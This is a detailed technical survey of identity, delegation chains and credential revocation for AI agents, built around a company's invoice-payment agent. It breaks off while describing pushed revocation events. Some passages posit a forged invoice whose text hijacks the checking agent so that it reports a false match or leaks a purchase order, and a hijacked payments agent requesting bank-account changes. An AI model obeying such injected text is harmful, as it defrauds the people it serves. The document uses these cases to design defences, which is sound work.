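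It is less clear what counts as one agent. Kasselman and colleagues want an identifier that stays stable for the life of the workload identity, but they don't settle whether five running copies of the payments agent should share one. A shared identifier keeps policy simple because the company grants payment rights once, but the company can't tell which copy made a payment or block one copy without blocking all five. Separate identifiers solve both problems, but the policy then has to cover identifiers that didn't exist a minute ago.

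A company could combine the two with an identifier such as `spiffe://company.example/finance/payments-agent/run-0412`. Policy would apply to everything under `payments-agent`, and the log would also record the run number. The identifier wouldn't show that the company had switched the agent to a different model unless the provisioning check covered the model. No check on the software would detect that an invoice had misled the model.

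### What the Kasselman draft recommends

Kasselman and colleagues arrange the work in layers. From the bottom up, these are identifiers, credentials, provisioning, authentication and authorization, with monitoring, policy and compliance above them. Each layer relies on those below it, so a payment service can't sensibly authorize an agent it hasn't authenticated.

Under their recommendations, Alice signs in with a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey, and approves the agent's access at the bank. The agent then authenticates with its own short-lived credential instead of a permanent client secret. The payment service must consider both the agent, identified in `client_id`, and Alice, identified in `sub`. If the agent calls a tool that needs another service, the tool exchanges the token it received for a new one. Kasselman and colleagues call forwarding the original token an antipattern,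 because every service that receives it could leak or misuse it.

Putting the agent in `client_id` works when each agent is a separate client, but not for the company's shared finance application, which is the arrangement McGuinness has in mind.

The draft is weakest on approvals in the middle of a job. Kasselman and colleagues suggest Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a protocol that could send a prompt to Alice's phone. They concede that CIBA only covers approvals the client starts, and that it fits poorly when approval turns out to be needed during execution. If the bank decided at invoice 60 that a payment needed Alice's confirmation, another mechanism would have to connect that decision to a new request from the agent.

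The draft also leaves the policy format and compliance criteria to each organization, since these depend on local rules and risks. That is reasonable, but two companies could both follow the draft while one limits its agent to $10,000 per payment and the other sets no limit.

### Letting the company's identity provider decide

The checking agent needs purchase orders before it can approve invoices. Suppose they are in another vendor's procurement service, which employees sign in to through the company's identity provider, the system that handles single sign-on. With ordinary OAuth, Alice would approve the agent's connection at the procurement service, and the identity provider would have no record of it. The company could have hundreds of such connections that its security team doesn't know about.

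*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) has the identity provider mediate access between applications, an arrangement informally called Cross-App Access.

1. Alice signs in to the agent's application through the identity provider. The application receives an ID token, a signed record of who she is.
2. The application sends the ID token back to the identity provider and requests a grant for the procurement service.
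3. The identity provider checks whether the company allows this application to act for Alice there, and with which scopes. If so, it signs a grant addressed to the procurement service's authorization server.
4. The application presents the grant to that server, which applies its own policy and issues an access token.
5. The agent uses the access token to read the purchase orders.

Alice doesn't see a second consent screen, because the company gave its permission in advance. The company can now refuse new grants for an agent from one place. But Alice may not know which services the agent is using in her name. The access tokens still have her in `sub`, although the company decided to allow the access.

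The procurement service can still narrow the access or reject the grant, and nobody can reuse the grant at a different vendor. But the method works only where both sides already trust the same identity provider.

The grant also does little to identify the agent. A request may include an actor token, and the grant may include an `act` claim, but Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for processing both to later extensions. They warn that, without good rules, an application could combine Alice's valid token with the token of an unrelated, less trusted agent and obtain a grant that overstates the agent's authority. They add that the client's identity is no substitute for the actor's. This fits awkwardly with the Kasselman draft, which Parecki and Campbell also co-wrote and which uses `client_id` for the agent. For now, a company can use the grant to control which applications reach the procurement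 service, but if several agents share an application, the service may not be able to identify which one is calling.

The OAuth working group issued a call for adoption of *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* (Parecki, 2025) on 25 August 2025. The group adopted the document and published revision 04 on 21 May 2026. In October it was still a working-group draft, due to expire on 22 November unless the group posted a new version. The identity-chaining specification it builds on is further along.

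### Carrying the request's context inside the bank

Once the bank accepts the agent's request, the bank's payment service may call a fraud-screening service, a ledger and a notification service. In the simplest design, the payment service forwards the agent's access token to each of them. If one of these services writes the token to a log, an attacker who reads the log could use the token to start a new payment for a larger amount.

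*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) defines a token that replaces the access token inside one trusted domain. The payment service exchanges the access token for a transaction token, which could contain Alice's identity, the amount of $4,200 and a unique transaction number. The ledger can check that the payment it receives matches the token. An attacker who copies the token can't change the amount to $9,000, use the token for another payment or present it at the bank's public entrance as an access token. The token also expires quickly.

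A transaction token carries the identities of the user and the workload through the chain of calls. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual draft, extends the token to identify an agent explicitly. The April version added two fields, `actor` and `principal`. By May, Raut had replaced them with `act` and the existing `sub`, which aligned the draft with Token Exchange and meant developers did not have to learn another pair of names for the same parties.

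The OAuth group has reached consensus on the base specification, a draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues. Rifaat Shekh-Yusef still has to complete a write-up before the draft goes to the IESG.

### Does knowing who acted show that the action was authorized?

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for these mechanisms in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning whose first author also edited the OpenID Foundation's whitepaper. They want anyone running a service or agent that deals with an AI agent to be able to verify that the latter is an AI agent, acts for a specific human user, and has permission for what it is doing.

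They start from the uncontroversial premise that agents are most useful where they can also do damage, as with private accounts, sensitive records and money. They also argue that limits on the user's side aren't enough. A traveler could give an agent a credit card number and tell it to stay within budget, but the agent may make a mistake or an attacker may manipulate it, and the airline wouldn't know about the budget. The traveler would be safer if a booking service stored the card, authenticated the agent and enforced a spending limit. This is the strongest part of the argument, and it applies to Alice. The bank can enforce her $10,000 limit on every payment, while a limit in the agent's prompt depends on the model following it.

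South and colleagues also claim that services would make better decisions if they had information about an agent's limitations. In their example, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials and gets access to every patient record. The agent can't process video, so it bases a diagnosis on the text alone and misses a specialist's recording. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have requested a human review. This is a weaker case for delegation because the problem is the agent's ability, not its authority. Someone would have to vouch for the description of the agent's abilities, and the portal would need a rule for acting on it.

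When agents deal with each other, a secure connection doesn't prove whom each one represents. South and colleagues imagine an impostor posing as a hospital to file fraudulent claims with an insurer's agent. Mutual authentication would stop the impostor, but not a false claim from the real hospital's agent. South and colleagues would also let websites that exclude bots admit agents with verified people behind them. This is more precise than a blanket ban, but more websites could learn who their visitors are.

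The paper's last premise is that existing protocols can support all this. Alice would register her agent with an OpenID provider and issue it a delegation token, and services could verify both her identity and the delegation with the provider. The later drafts partly support this premise. Token Exchange can already identify both the user and the agent, but the Identity Assertion grant still lacks rules for the actor. The paper also requires a specific human user, which excludes the agent that pays the rent under the company's standing authority.

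The main objection is that a service can identify exactly who acted and still be unable to determine whether the action was authorized. South and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, since they distinguish authentication from authorization and want services to verify permission as well as identity. McGuinness says explicitly that his profile identifies the actor, but that whether the actor may act for Alice depends on local policy or an agreement between the organizations.

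Even a verified permission can be too broad. The `payments:create` permission would let the payments agent pay the forged invoice, even though Alice never agreed to pay a fraudster. South and colleagues propose translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit. Such rules could restrict the agent to Alice's 200 invoices and the bank accounts already on file, which would block a payment to a new account number. They wouldn't help if the forged invoice was already on her list and used an account on file.

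After the fraud, the token at least helps Alice show that she didn't send the payment herself. But the error began when the checking agent reported a match, and the payments agent's token doesn't identify the checking agent.

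## Passing authority along a chain of agents

The payments agent's token doesn't identify the checking agent because Alice gave the authority to pay to the payments agent, and it never passed through the checker. The checker received only the authority to read an invoice and its purchase order, and it sent back an answer. A delegation record shows who gave which rights to whom, but not whose advice an agent followed. Investigating the forged invoice therefore also requires a log of the two agents' messages to each other, like the one Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose. Delegation rules can still limit the damage if someone hijacks one of the agents.

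### Attenuation

Attenuation means passing on less authority than one holds. To define it exactly, let Rₙ be the set of requests that the party at hop n may make, and let tₙ be the time its authority expires. Alice is at hop 0. A chain attenuates if, at every hop:

Rₙ₊₁ ⊆ Rₙ and tₙ₊₁ ≤ tₙ

Every request open to one party must also be open to the party before it, and no party's authority may outlast its predecessor's. The last agent in the chain therefore can't do anything Alice couldn't, however many hops separate them. Alice's chain could look like this:

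| Hop | Holder | Requests it may make | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alice | Pay any supplier, read her department's invoices and purchase orders, edit supplier records | 17:00 |
| 1 | Payments agent | Pay the 200 listed invoices, up to $10,000 each; read those invoices and their purchase orders | 12:00 |
| 2 | Checking agent | Read invoice 60 and its purchase order | 09:25 |

If text in invoice 60 hijacks the checker, the checker can leak one purchase order or report a false match, but it can't pay anyone or change a supplier's bank account.

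Under this rule, the payments agent must hold the right to read all 200 purchase orders so that it can grant access to them one at a time, even though it never opens one. Anyone who hijacks the agent gets that right too.

Attenuation also limits each chain separately. Two helpers could each receive the payments agent's full budget and together spend twice that amount, like the flight and hotel agents in Chen and colleagues' example. Preventing this requires a component that tracks their combined spending.

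### The confused deputy

Suppose instead that the checker is a shared company service with its own permission to read every purchase order. A forged invoice in Alice's batch lists the number of a genuine legal department order that Alice has no right to see. The payments agent forwards the invoice to the checker, which uses its own permission to look up the order. It reports a match, so the payments agent pays the invoice.

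Each permission check passed because the checker may read any order and the payments agent may pay any invoice in the batch. The checker acted as a confused deputy by using its own authority on a resource that someone else had chosen. Zagidulin and Caballero trace the problem to ambient authority, which a program has because of its identity and can apply to any request it handles. They propose sending a permission with each request that specifies both the resource and the action. The checker could then read the legal department's order only if the payments agent sent it permission to do so. The payments agent has no such permission, so the lookup would fail.

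Letting the checker inherit all of Alice's permissions would also protect the legal department's order, but a hijacked checker could then do everything Alice can. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) calls this an over-privileged deputy and wants a service to allow an action only if the agent has authority for it and the person it acts for is entitled to that particular resource.

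A more specific permission gives more protection. If a permission covers a whole folder of orders, an attacker can still choose any order in it. Neither remedy would detect a forged invoice that quotes one of Alice's own orders.

### OAuth: a token exchange at every hop

With OAuth, an authorization server handles each hop. The payments agent sends its token to the server and requests a narrower one for the checker. The decoded result could include:

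```json
{
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.example",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "checking-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "payments-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. Jones and colleagues allow a service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to grant access. Earlier actors are included only for information. The procurement service can log that the request came through the payments agent, but refusing the request for that reason would violate the specification.

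Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, in their draft on actor chains, point out that Token Exchange also has no rules for preserving or validating the delegation path across exchanges. The authorization server signs the token as a whole, so the procurement service has to trust that the server recorded the earlier hops correctly. In the June version, they propose six ways to handle the path, including disclosing every actor, some of them or only the current one.

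Liu and colleagues propose a `delegation_chain` claim whose records do count in the access decision:

1. The payments agent sends the authorization server its own token, the checker's identity and the policy it wants to pass on.
2. The server checks that the token is valid and permits delegation, that the requested scope is narrower, and that the checker's credentials are genuine. It can also limit the length of the chain, and the recommended default is five hops.
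3. The server signs a record of who delegated to whom and when. The record can include the policy, a readable summary and a reference to evidence of Alice's approval. The checker's new token contains this record and still has Alice in `sub`.
4. The procurement service verifies the signature on every record. It also checks that the records join up, that no policy is broader than the one before it, and that the chain leads back to a token Alice authorized.

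The payments agent can also sign the record, so that a compromised authorization server can't fabricate a delegation by itself. This protection works only if the agent signs and the service checks the signature, and Liu and colleagues recommend both steps but require neither.

The rule on narrowing needs more work. In one place Liu and colleagues require each policy to be a "strict subset" of the previous one, but in another they allow the two to be equal. Under the strict version, a checker whose only right is to read one order couldn't pass that right to a replacement.

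The paper's worked example also appears to break the rule. One agent passes on a policy that allows the actions `cart_op` and `inventory_op`, and the next agent passes on a policy that allows `inventory_check`. A person would probably read a check as a kind of inventory operation, but a program comparing the strings would find an action that the earlier policy doesn't allow. The user had approved only "manage cart", so the earlier policy had already expanded the authority by including `inventory_op`.

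Every hop in this design needs a reachable authorization server. Alice's run would need one exchange every 20 seconds, a trivial load. Relying on the server matters more for agents that start thousands of helpers a minute or have an intermittent connection. There is also little experience using the server as a record of the chain. Zagidulin and Caballero know of no deployment whose authorization server exposes the full history of the delegations it handled.

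### Capabilities: a narrower grant signed locally

A capability is a credential that names a resource and the actions allowed on it, and anyone who validly holds it may take those actions. Zagidulin and Caballero examine two main formats, Authorization Capabilities (zCaps) and the User-Controlled Authorization Network (UCAN). In both, authority starts with the resource's owner, and no authorization server is involved. Each holder delegates by signing a narrower capability with its own key.

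In Alice's case, the procurement service recognizes her company's key as the owner of the company's orders. The company signs a capability for Alice, she signs a narrower one for the payments agent, and the payments agent signs one for the checker. In simplified form, without its signature, the checker's zCap could look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "urn:uuid:7d1e",
  "parentCapability": "urn:uuid:52ab",
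  "controller": "did:key:checking-agent",
  "invocationTarget": "https://orders.example/batch-11/order-4471",
  "allowedAction": ["read"],
  "expires": "2026-11-02T09:25:00Z"
}
```

The `controller` field identifies the key that may use the capability. The checker signs its request with that key and attaches the whole chain. The procurement service then verifies the chain as follows:

1. It looks up the owner's key in its own records.
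2. It checks that each capability has a signature from the key that the previous one authorized.
3. It checks that no step adds an action, extends the expiry time or goes outside the previous target.
4. It checks that the key in the last capability signed the request.

The service can do all this without a network connection, although it still has to learn about revocations from somewhere.

A zCap holder narrows the target by lengthening its web address, here from `/batch-11` to `/batch-11/order-4471`. That works for resources arranged in folders but is awkward otherwise. Each zCap has a single target, so if the 200 invoices were scattered across suppliers' folders, the payments agent would need 200 zCaps. A UCAN holder narrows the command instead. A UCAN for `/crud` covers `/crud/read` but not `/stack/pop`. It can also restrict a command's arguments, such as the amount of a payment.

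Alice's $10,000 limit is therefore easier to express in a UCAN. The zCap format reserves a field for extra conditions, called caveats, but Zagidulin and Caballero found that current deployments don't use it. However, KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System), which builds on zCaps and comes from a Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) working group, defines a `MaxAmount` caveat, which each delegate must keep or lower.

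A locally signed grant can still be broad. For example, UCAN includes a pattern called Powerline, which automatically passes an agent's future delegations to another agent. The UCAN specification includes a warning to developers to use it with care.

The larger weakness is accountability. A zCap or UCAN chain proves that one key gave authority to another, but it doesn't show whether the second key belongs to a person or an AI agent, or which company is responsible for it. KYA-OS adds typed identities and a responsible party, but it requires the service to fetch the chain from a registry, which removes some of the independence that makes capabilities attractive.

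### AAuth: a server that judges each hop

AAuth keeps authority on a server but drops the rule that each hop must be a subset of the one before. Its current draft is Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*. The protocol has six roles:

- The **person** is Alice, and the **agent** is the software acting for her.
- The **agent provider** manages a group of agents and issues their identities.
- The **person server** represents Alice, obtains her consent and arranges authorization for her agents. She chooses it herself, although an employer would probably want to choose it for work like this.
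- The **resource** is the service that the agent wants to use.
- The **access server** applies the resource's policy.

If the checker needs a purchase order, it first identifies itself to the procurement service with an agent token. The service returns a resource token that specifies the access required. The checker sends this to Alice's person server, which decides whether the request fits her task and, if it does, issues an auth token. The checker uses the auth token to read the order. It signs every request, so a stolen token is useless without the checker's key.

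Simpler arrangements need fewer of these parts. Zagidulin and Caballero evaluated version 10, from August 2026, which had four access modes:

| Mode | How the resource decides |
|---|---|
| Identity-based | It verifies the agent's signature and applies its own rules to that agent |
| Resource-managed | It handles authorization itself and may give the agent a token for later calls |
| Asserted by the person server | The person server vouches for Alice and issues an auth token after consent |
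| Federated | An access server joins the process across a further trust boundary |

The identity-based mode replaces API keys with signatures, which are harder to steal, but it does not solve the confused deputy problem because the agent's identity alone determines its access. By version 11, dated 25 September, Hardt had defined five modes, including separate ones for the person's identity and for authorization by the person server.

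An AAuth agent can involve another agent by starting a sub-agent or by calling an independent agent that holds its own grant from the person server. Every authorization request from a sub-agent goes through its parent, which can refuse or narrow it, and a sub-agent can't start sub-agents of its own. Hardt deliberately doesn't require an independent agent's scope to be a subset of the calling agent's. In version 10 he explained that the person server evaluates each hop against the mission, AAuth's record of the task, and he called this "more flexible than algebraic attenuation rules".

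The clearest argument for his choice is that attenuation requires an agent to hold every right it passes on. Under AAuth, the payments agent can hold only payment rights and the checker only reading rights, so an attacker who hijacks one doesn't gain the other's rights. If invoice 60 turns out to be in euros, the person server can also grant a currency agent access that the payments agent wasn't given at 09:00.

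The objection to this approach is that the procurement service can no longer verify for itself that the authority stayed within limits. It relies on the person server's decision, and AAuth doesn't specify the policy for making that decision. Suppose a hijacked payments agent asks an agent that maintains supplier records to change a bank account. Under a subset rule, the request fails because the payments agent never had that right, but under AAuth it fails only if the person server determines that changing bank accounts isn't part of paying invoices.

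Capabilities can also keep the two sets of rights apart. Alice could sign one capability for the payments agent and another directly for the checker, so neither agent passes anything to the other. This weakens Hardt's argument when the needs are known in advance, as most of Alice's are. His design has an advantage when a need appears halfway through and she isn't there to sign, but then a server decides for her what her instructions covered.

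### Should a principal be able to forbid further delegation?

Many organizations want a rule against further delegation. In Liu and colleagues' proposal, the authorization server must check that a token permits delegation and can mark some scopes as non-delegatable. None of the capability formats has a rule against further delegation. Zagidulin and Caballero say that capability designers widely regard such a ban as an anti-pattern, because an agent that isn't allowed to delegate can still relay another agent's requests or share its own key.

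Suppose Alice's company forbids the payments agent to delegate, but the agent takes instructions from a contractor's agent and sends the payments itself. The ban has made this arrangement harder to detect, because the bank sees only the payments agent. If the company had allowed delegation, the contractor's agent could have had its own key and a lower limit, and the company could have cut it off separately.

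A ban can still be useful even though a service can't enforce it. The program around a well-behaved agent can obey the ban, and a company that finds a violation can hold the agent's operator to it. Relaying also keeps the payments agent involved in every request, so the contractor's agent loses access when the payments agent stops relaying. A ban therefore works better as a recorded instruction than as a security barrier. Zagidulin and Caballero want a similar advisory rule, which the recipient could break without invalidating the request, with a place to record why. They found no specification that supports one.

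### How the Decentralized Identity Foundation scored the designs

The DIF working group reached consensus on Zagidulin and Caballero's evaluation on 17 November 2026, and the foundation's steering committee still had to approve it. The evaluation has seven required criteria and an optional one, proof of possession. It also covers Cedar, a policy language that originated at Amazon, and AuthZEN, the OpenID Foundation's interface for requesting policy decisions. These are the main verdicts:

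| Criterion | OAuth | AAuth | zCaps and UCAN | KYA-OS | Cedar | AuthZEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | Through the server only | Partial | Yes | Yes | Partial | No |
| Tells the agent from the principal | Yes, with key-based client login | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes, in its data model | Partial |
| Resists confused deputies | Partial | Yes, except in identity-based mode | Yes | Yes | No | No |
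| Expresses policies | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes, except advisory rules | Partial |
| Supports chains | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Works across organizations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | Partial | No |
| Holder or chain member can revoke | Partial | Partial | Yes | Partial | Partial | Partial, in draft |
| Proof of possession | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

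Most of AuthZEN's low scores reflect its purpose, which is to send authorization requests to a policy engine rather than to delegate authority. Among the others, the formats best at passing authority along are weak at expressing who is responsible and under what conditions. Cedar is nearly the opposite, strong at expressing these but weak at passing authority along. Its designers kept the language simple enough for software to prove that one policy permits nothing another forbids, the comparison required in Liu and colleagues' example.

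Zagidulin and Caballero conclude that capabilities are "the only viable backbone" for passing authority between agents, but they don't think capabilities are sufficient. They would have an identity system establish who is at the start of the chain, a capability chain carry the authority, a policy language such as Cedar express the conditions, and signed requests prove possession. No standard currently defines how to combine any two of the specifications they surveyed in this way.

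Zagidulin and Caballero's conclusion depends partly on what they chose to measure. Their criteria largely follow Stiegler's list of seven aspects of sharing, and designs also earn credit for letting a holder revoke its own authority. The criteria leave out deployment, available tools and the cost of switching, where OAuth would do best. Zagidulin and Caballero acknowledge that almost all production systems use OAuth 2.0. Designs also lose no credit for lacking a no-delegation rule, so the criteria assume the capability side of that dispute.

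The gap between capabilities and OAuth is smaller for Alice than the table's scores suggest, because her bank's server is normally online and she has little need to delegate offline. The scores are a better guide for agents that work across organizations with no shared server.

### Delegation between organizations

Suppose an outside accounting firm runs the checking agent, and the purchase orders are in a vendor's procurement service. The vendor has to decide on a request from the firm's agent under authority that came from Alice's company. Reece sets ten requirements for this kind of case in an individual draft and deliberately proposes no mechanism:

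| Requirement | What it means for the procurement service |
|---|---|
| R1. Recursive attenuation | It can verify that no hop passed on more than it had |
| R2. Cross-organizational verification | It can check the authority without a prior agreement for this interaction |
| R3. No runtime callback | It can decide without calling Alice's company during the request |
| R4. Proof of possession | It can confirm that the sender holds the right key |
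| R5. Principal binding | It can verify that no agent replaced Alice with someone else |
| R6. Dual-axis authorization | It considers both the agent's authority and Alice's entitlement to the order |
| R7. Bounded staleness | It can authenticate revocation data offline and refuse if the data is too old |
| R8. Composable audit | Its tamper-evident records can be joined with the other parties' |
| R9. Format independence | It can keep its existing identity and messaging systems |
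| R10. Approval at execution | For designated actions, it gets evidence, usable only once, that a person approved exactly this action |

Reece knows of no widely deployed mechanism that lets a service meet all of these requirements. Capabilities nearly meet R1, R3 and R4, but they don't identify the person a key belongs to, which R5 requires. R3 and R7 also conflict, because a service that makes no call during the request may accept an agent that Alice's company has just cut off.

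R2 depends on an initial step to establish that the public key belongs to the real accounting firm. Software can fetch the key automatically, but no protocol can remove the need for that step. Reece argues that the parties only have to take this step once, because later keys can be linked to the first.

All ten requirements also assume that the agent can get access only through delegation. If the firm's agent also has Alice's password, a valid delegation chain doesn't prove that the agent acted under it.

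To meet R1, an unfamiliar service must be able to compare two sets of limits. Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, proposes four types of constraint, each with its own rule for narrowing:

| Type | Alice's constraint | What a delegate may do |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric limit | Amount no more than $10,000 | Lower the ceiling |
| Time window | 09:00 to 12:00 on 2 November | Shorten the window |
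| List | Suppliers already on file | Remove suppliers or add exclusions |
| Text pattern | Invoice names starting with `batch-11/` | Match fewer names |

A delegate must keep every constraint it received, because dropping one would widen its authority. The service refuses a request that violates any constraint, lacks a field that a constraint refers to, or comes with a constraint of an unknown type. The service can add its own restrictions but can't relax those in the credential. Checking these limits takes only simple comparisons, which avoids the ambiguity in Liu and colleagues' policies. But the basic constraints apply to one request at a time, so they don't limit the total across requests. Madhira leaves that to optional extensions, which need a shared record of past spending.

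As written, Madhira's procedure for checking a chain requires the service to trust the issuer of every credential in it. The payments agent issued the checker's credential, so the service would have to list the payments agent as a trusted issuer in advance. This would make the procedure hard to use when agents are frequently added and removed. A zCap service only needs to recognize the owner at the start of the chain.

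This matters less to Madhira because his default advice is not to delegate between organizations. He argues that a chain of signatures shows where authority came from, but not who controlled the software that used it or which organization's rules applied. A break-in at one company could also expose authority that another had granted. He would instead have the procurement service authorize the accounting firm's agent directly, and Alice's company would call that agent as a service.

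That makes responsibility clearer, but it can bring back the confused deputy problem. If the firm's agent has standing permission to read orders for all its clients, a forged invoice from one client could make it look up another client's order. The firm would still need Reece's R6, a check that the client behind the request is entitled to that order. In Alice's case, the payments agent can more simply send the purchase order along with the invoice, so that the firm's agent needs no access to the procurement service.

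When an agent has to carry authority to another organization, the two organizations need to agree on what the limits on that authority mean. If Alice's company limits `amount` and the bank calls the same field `payment_total`, Madhira's rules make the bank refuse a valid payment. He proposes a small shared vocabulary with additions for each industry. Zagidulin and Caballero put the lack of a common vocabulary first among the gaps they found, but they suggest a less ambitious fix, in which each service publishes its own terms as part of its programming interface. That would be enough for Alice's company, because it knows which bank it is writing the limits for.

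## Withdrawing credentials while the agent is running

Limits on amounts, suppliers and times don't help if Alice's company wants to stop a payment run that stays within them. Suppose Alice's manager learns at 09:12, twelve minutes into the run, that someone has tampered with the supplier list. The agent has made 36 payments and has 164 left. Revoking its authority can't reverse the 36, because revocation only affects later requests. How many of the 164 go through depends on how soon the revocation reaches each service that accepts the agent's authority.

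### Four ways to end an agent's access

| Event | What happens | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The token reaches the end time that its issuer set in advance | The agent can use a refresh token to get another |
| Revocation | Someone withdraws the authority for good before that time | A service that hasn't heard about it still accepts the token |
| Suspension | Someone withdraws the authority for now and may restore it | The same delay, both when suspending and when restoring |
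| Stopping the process | The company shuts down the program that runs the agent | The token stays valid, so anyone with a usable copy can continue |

If the company runs the agent itself, stopping the process is probably the manager's fastest option. But helper agents elsewhere keep running, and the company's platform may restart the agent. A thief who already has the tokens, as in the Salesloft Drift theft of 2025, can also still use them. The manager should therefore revoke the credentials as well.

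Suspension is useful when a manager suspects a problem but hasn't confirmed it. None of the four events depends on whether the job still needs doing, so a token can stay valid after it is no longer needed.

### What a revocation request covers

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, define OAuth's standard request:

1. The client sends the token to the authorization server's revocation endpoint, along with its own credentials.
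2. The server authenticates the client and checks that it issued the token to that client.
3. The server invalidates the token and returns a success code.

This request is designed for cleaning up after a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and the specification says it isn't generally meant as a defense against token theft and abuse. Only the client that received a token can make the request. The manager would therefore have to get the payments agent, or the program around it, to cancel its own token, or else use an administration page at the bank, which the specification allows for but doesn't define.

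The refresh token is the one to revoke first, because a client that revokes only its access token may be able to get a new one seconds later. Servers must support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended. A server that supports both should respond to a revoked refresh token by invalidating every access token from the same grant. When a client revokes an access token, the server is allowed, but not required, to revoke the refresh token too.

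The success code is weak evidence that the token was revoked, because the server returns the same code for a token it doesn't recognize. A request with a mistyped token therefore appears to succeed while the real token still works. If the server replies that it is unavailable, the client must assume that the token still exists.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) would give a company's security team a more direct route. A security tool or an outside identity provider could tell an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again. This would stop the payments agent but also cut off Alice and any other agent working for her. The February version is an individual draft that expires on 29 August 2026.

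Both kinds of request go to the authorization server, but a payment service that checks signatures locally never contacts that server. "OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation" (Lodderstedt et al., 2013) acknowledges that revoking a self-contained token immediately requires a separate exchange between the authorization server and the service that accepts the token, and that no standard for this exchange existed at the time.

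### Counting the payments at risk

The exposure window starts when someone decides to revoke and ends when the last enforcement point stops accepting the old authority. The general rule is:

actions at risk = action rate × exposure window

The agent makes three payments a minute, so the bank's choice of mechanism has a large effect. The table assumes that the revocation takes effect at the authorization server at minute 12, any refresh token stops working at the same time, and every later payment is for Alice's $10,000 limit.

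| How the bank checks | Exposure window | Further payments | Most money at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally, with a 60-minute token issued at minute 0 | 48 minutes | Up to 144 | $1,440,000 |
| Locally, with 5-minute tokens, the latest issued at minute 10 | 3 minutes | Up to 9 | $90,000 |
| By introspection, with answers cached for 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds | At most 2 | $20,000 |

The multiplication gives 1.5 payments for introspection, which rounds up to 2 because payments are whole. With 5-minute tokens, 15 payments could pass if the server had issued a token just before the manager acted, but the average is 7.5 if revocations come at random moments.

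Time also passes between the manager's decision to withdraw the agent's credentials and the request to do so. If the manager spends four minutes finding the right page, the agent makes another 12 payments in that time, whichever mechanism the bank uses.

Under this rule, a delay that is tolerable for employees may be too long for agents. A clerk who pays one invoice every ten minutes would make at most five payments in the 48-minute window. An agent that reads 50 customer records a second would read 1,500 in the 30-second window that looks safe for Alice.

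A company can also use the rule to work out the longest window it can accept. If Alice's company can tolerate five payments after a revocation, the window can be no longer than 5 ÷ 3 minutes, or 100 seconds. The company then can't use tokens that last an hour unless the bank has another way to learn of a revocation.

### Checking with the issuer, or issuing shorter tokens

Introspection gives the bank a shorter window but adds traffic. A 30-second cache would reduce the calls for Alice's run from 200 to about 100, because a cached answer would cover every other payment. Richer suggests that highly sensitive environments turn caching off, and he forbids keeping an answer past the token's stated expiry. One call every 20 seconds is a small burden for payments of this size, but checking every read would be a larger one for the agent that reads 50 records a second. The service also depends on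 the issuer being reachable, and the issuer learns when and where the agent uses its token.

With short-lived tokens, requests to the authorization server come from the agent instead of the payment service. The agent needs 14 five-minute tokens to complete the 67-minute run. The payment service needs no new software, so this is the easiest improvement for a bank that already checks tokens locally. However, if the authorization server is down for more than five minutes, the agent stops even though nobody has revoked anything.

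A company can sometimes withdraw an agent's access without changing its token. If the company's gateway queries a policy decision point before each payment, an administrator can add a rule there that denies every request from the payments agent. Zagidulin and Caballero note that some systems keep copies of the policy at many enforcement points, and those copies change only when they next refresh. The exposure window then depends on the refresh interval instead of the token's lifetime.

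### Publishing the status of many tokens at once

A status list reduces the number of calls to the issuer by covering many tokens in one download. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, specify how it works:

1. When the issuer creates a token, it gives the token a position in a list and writes the position and the list's web address into the token.
2. The issuer records each token's status at its position, as one or more bits. The value 0 means valid, 1 means invalid and 2 means suspended.
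3. The issuer compresses and signs the list, and a server publishes it.
4. The bank first checks the agent's token in the usual way. It then downloads the list, verifies the signature and reads the value at the token's position.

At one bit per token, a list of a million tokens is 125 kilobytes before compression. A list that includes suspension needs at least two bits per token. The issuer can see that the bank downloaded the list but not which token the bank was checking, so this method is more private than introspection. Including suspension reduces that privacy, because anyone who can read the list and knows a token's position can see that its holder is temporarily restricted.

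A revocation is delayed first until the issuer publishes a new list, and then until the bank downloads it. Suppose the issuer publishes a list every five minutes and the bank keeps each copy for five minutes after downloading it. The issuer publishes at minute 10, the manager revokes at minute 12, and the bank downloads the minute-10 list at minute 14. The bank doesn't download another list until minute 19, so 21 payments go through after the revocation. Looker and colleagues recommend counting a copy's lifetime from the download because this spreads the load on the server. For critical uses, they also describe counting from the time the issuer signed the list. The bank would then download a new list at minute 15, and only nine payments would go through.

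By 3 November 2026, the specification had reached the RFC Editor, who prepares approved documents for publication. The IETF has recorded at least six implementations and noted that the European Union's digital identity wallet project is waiting for the specification. Much of the demand therefore comes from digital credentials that people hold for years, but Looker and colleagues also list OAuth access tokens as a use.

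### Pushing revocations to the bank

With every method so far, the bank has to check for a revocation or wait for a token to expire. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) instead lets one organization send another signed security events as they happen, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events about sessions. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as Final Specifications, along with RISC, which covers changes to account security. Tens of companies had worked on them for more than six years, according to *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* (Tulshibagwale, 2025).

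For Alice's run, the company's identity provider would be the transmitter and the bank the receiver:

1. The two organizations agree in advance which types of event the identity provider will send.
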